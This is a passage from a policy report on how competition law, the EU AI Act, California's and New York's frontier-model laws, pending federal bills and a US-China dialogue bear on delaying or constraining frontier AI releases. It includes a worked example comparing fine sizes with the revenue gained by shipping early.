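Companies that want to delay releases together also have to consider competition law. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and European law has a similar rule. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to release a model before March, customers could lose a choice. A court might accept safety as a justification, but the companies could not count on it.

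The closest precedent is a 1978 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who say that competing on launch dates is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

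Car makers have also got into trouble for holding back safety-related technology. In 1969 the American government accused manufacturers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the case was settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. AI developers would presumably agree to more protection, not less, but these cases show that regulators will examine an agreement about technology even if it does not fix prices.

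The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing test methods or publishing a common minimum standard is fairly safe, especially if any developer can take part and each remains free to exceed the standard. Agreeing when to launch, or which customers to refuse, is much riskier. The accord's plan for regular meetings on best practices looks closer to the first kind of agreement. Trump's signature does not provide immunity, because the Supreme Court held in a 1940 oil case that informal government approval does not make an unlawful agreement legal.

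A law could solve this problem. If Congress required every developer to wait for a test, the companies would not need to make an agreement with each other. Congress could also exempt specified safety agreements. Alternatively, the Justice Department could say in advance that it did not intend to challenge a particular plan, which would be quicker than legislation but give less certainty.

### What Europe requires

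The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and its weights against intruders. The Commission can tell a company that its measures are inadequate, so these duties go beyond disclosure. But the Act sets no minimum score for resisting jailbreaks, so how strong the safeguards must be will depend on how the Commission interprets words such as "adequate".

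The Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Publishing the weights exempts a developer from some paperwork but not from the duties on systemic risk. The Act therefore legally applies to both Chinese and open-weight developers, but the Commission would find it hard to collect a fine from a company with no European business, and it cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

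### What the American states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation.

The duty to follow a published framework makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but only while the promise remains in the framework. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. California's law would therefore have allowed Anthropic to drop its pause pledge, provided it explained why. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

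New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports, with a tighter reporting deadline than California's and penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has a frontier-model law too, which presumably requires outside evaluation. Baker Botts says the state rules that Anthropic's draft bill would override cover risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. All three laws can expose weak safeguards, but none appears to set a minimum strength for them.

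California's and New York's laws can cover companies based elsewhere if they offer their models in the state, and neither law generally exempts open-weight models. But the main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which may well leave out companies that give their best models away.

### How large a penalty has to be

A fine changes a developer's decision only if it outweighs what the developer gains by shipping early. Suppose a company has a turnover of €20 billion a year and a new model would raise its sales by 10%, or about €5.5 million a day.

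expected penalty = chance of a fine × size of the fine

The largest European fine would be 3% of €20 billion, or €600 million, equal to about 110 days of the extra sales. If the company sees a one-in-four chance of a fine, the expected penalty is €150 million, or about 27 days. A single $1 million penalty in California equals about four hours of those sales.

If this company cared only about sales revenue, even the maximum European fine would not be enough to make it wait six months for better safeguards. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is probably a stronger deterrent, because the company could lose all of the model's European sales. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these rules.

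### Congress after the elections

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Democrats won both houses in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new Congress meets in January. A bill will usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

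Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks the bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that overriding a veto would be hard unless Congress weakened it considerably. He sees better prospects for measures popular in both parties, such as requiring companies to protect their weights from Chinese theft before training more powerful models. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) also expects legislation to be hard to pass, because Trump resists anything that could slow an industry he considers critical to global competition.

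The table compares three federal bills with the draft that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | When the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | If it fails federal standards or seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | By refusing the approval needed for release |
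| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | If it is dangerous, though with no binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | If a judge agrees that it poses an imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to a common minimum standard, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three. Most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if it passed in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028. By then, open-weight developers could have matched several more generations of closed models.

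Anthropic's draft would protect companies from decisions like the one in June, because only the Commerce Department could act and it would have to persuade a federal judge. But the draft's "imminent" standard would be hard to meet in cases of misuse, because the government may know a safeguard is weak without knowing of anyone about to exploit it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

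Lawmakers also disagree about state laws. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked state rules on model development for three years, as Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports. None of the three newer bills overrides stronger state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues for a single federal law that would override them, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. A single law would make it easier to treat all rivals alike, but if its standard were weak, states couldn't set a stronger one.

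*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes rules closer to those for nuclear materials and dangerous germs. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would publish the levels within six months. Federal examiners inside the leading companies would then test whether each model's safeguards match its level and protect it from theft and misuse.

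Unlike the accord and the state laws, this would have the government rather than the developer decide what protection is adequate. But the framework's penalties are much narrower than its standards. They cover AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, where companies that knowingly hide serious risks could be liable for the resulting harm. The framework also offers no way to place examiners at a developer in Beijing.

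Senator Maria Cantwell, who may return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, published a similar plan in October. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes federal standards and independent audits that developers would have to pass before releasing the riskiest models.

The hearings already scheduled are mostly about chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, after Nvidia's chief executive faced questions about his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. Democrats have promised to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, but some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says divided government makes the scope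 and timing of any law uncertain.

### The dialogue with China

An American law would still leave Z.ai and DeepSeek free to publish models in China. In September the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before Trump's trip to Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover the sharing of good practice in testing models and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

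Trump and Xi Jinping met there on 19 November. Bessent later said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. At the same summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

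The two governments do not appear to have announced a common rule on safeguards or publishing weights. Three days before the meeting, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

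Sharing test methods would be a modest but useful start. If the United States and China measured a model's hacking ability in the same way, they could at least agree on when a new open-weight release was dangerous. After Z.ai's two-week delay, a longer one for the most dangerous models is conceivable. But China would have little reason to require one while the United States rejects international rules for its own companies.
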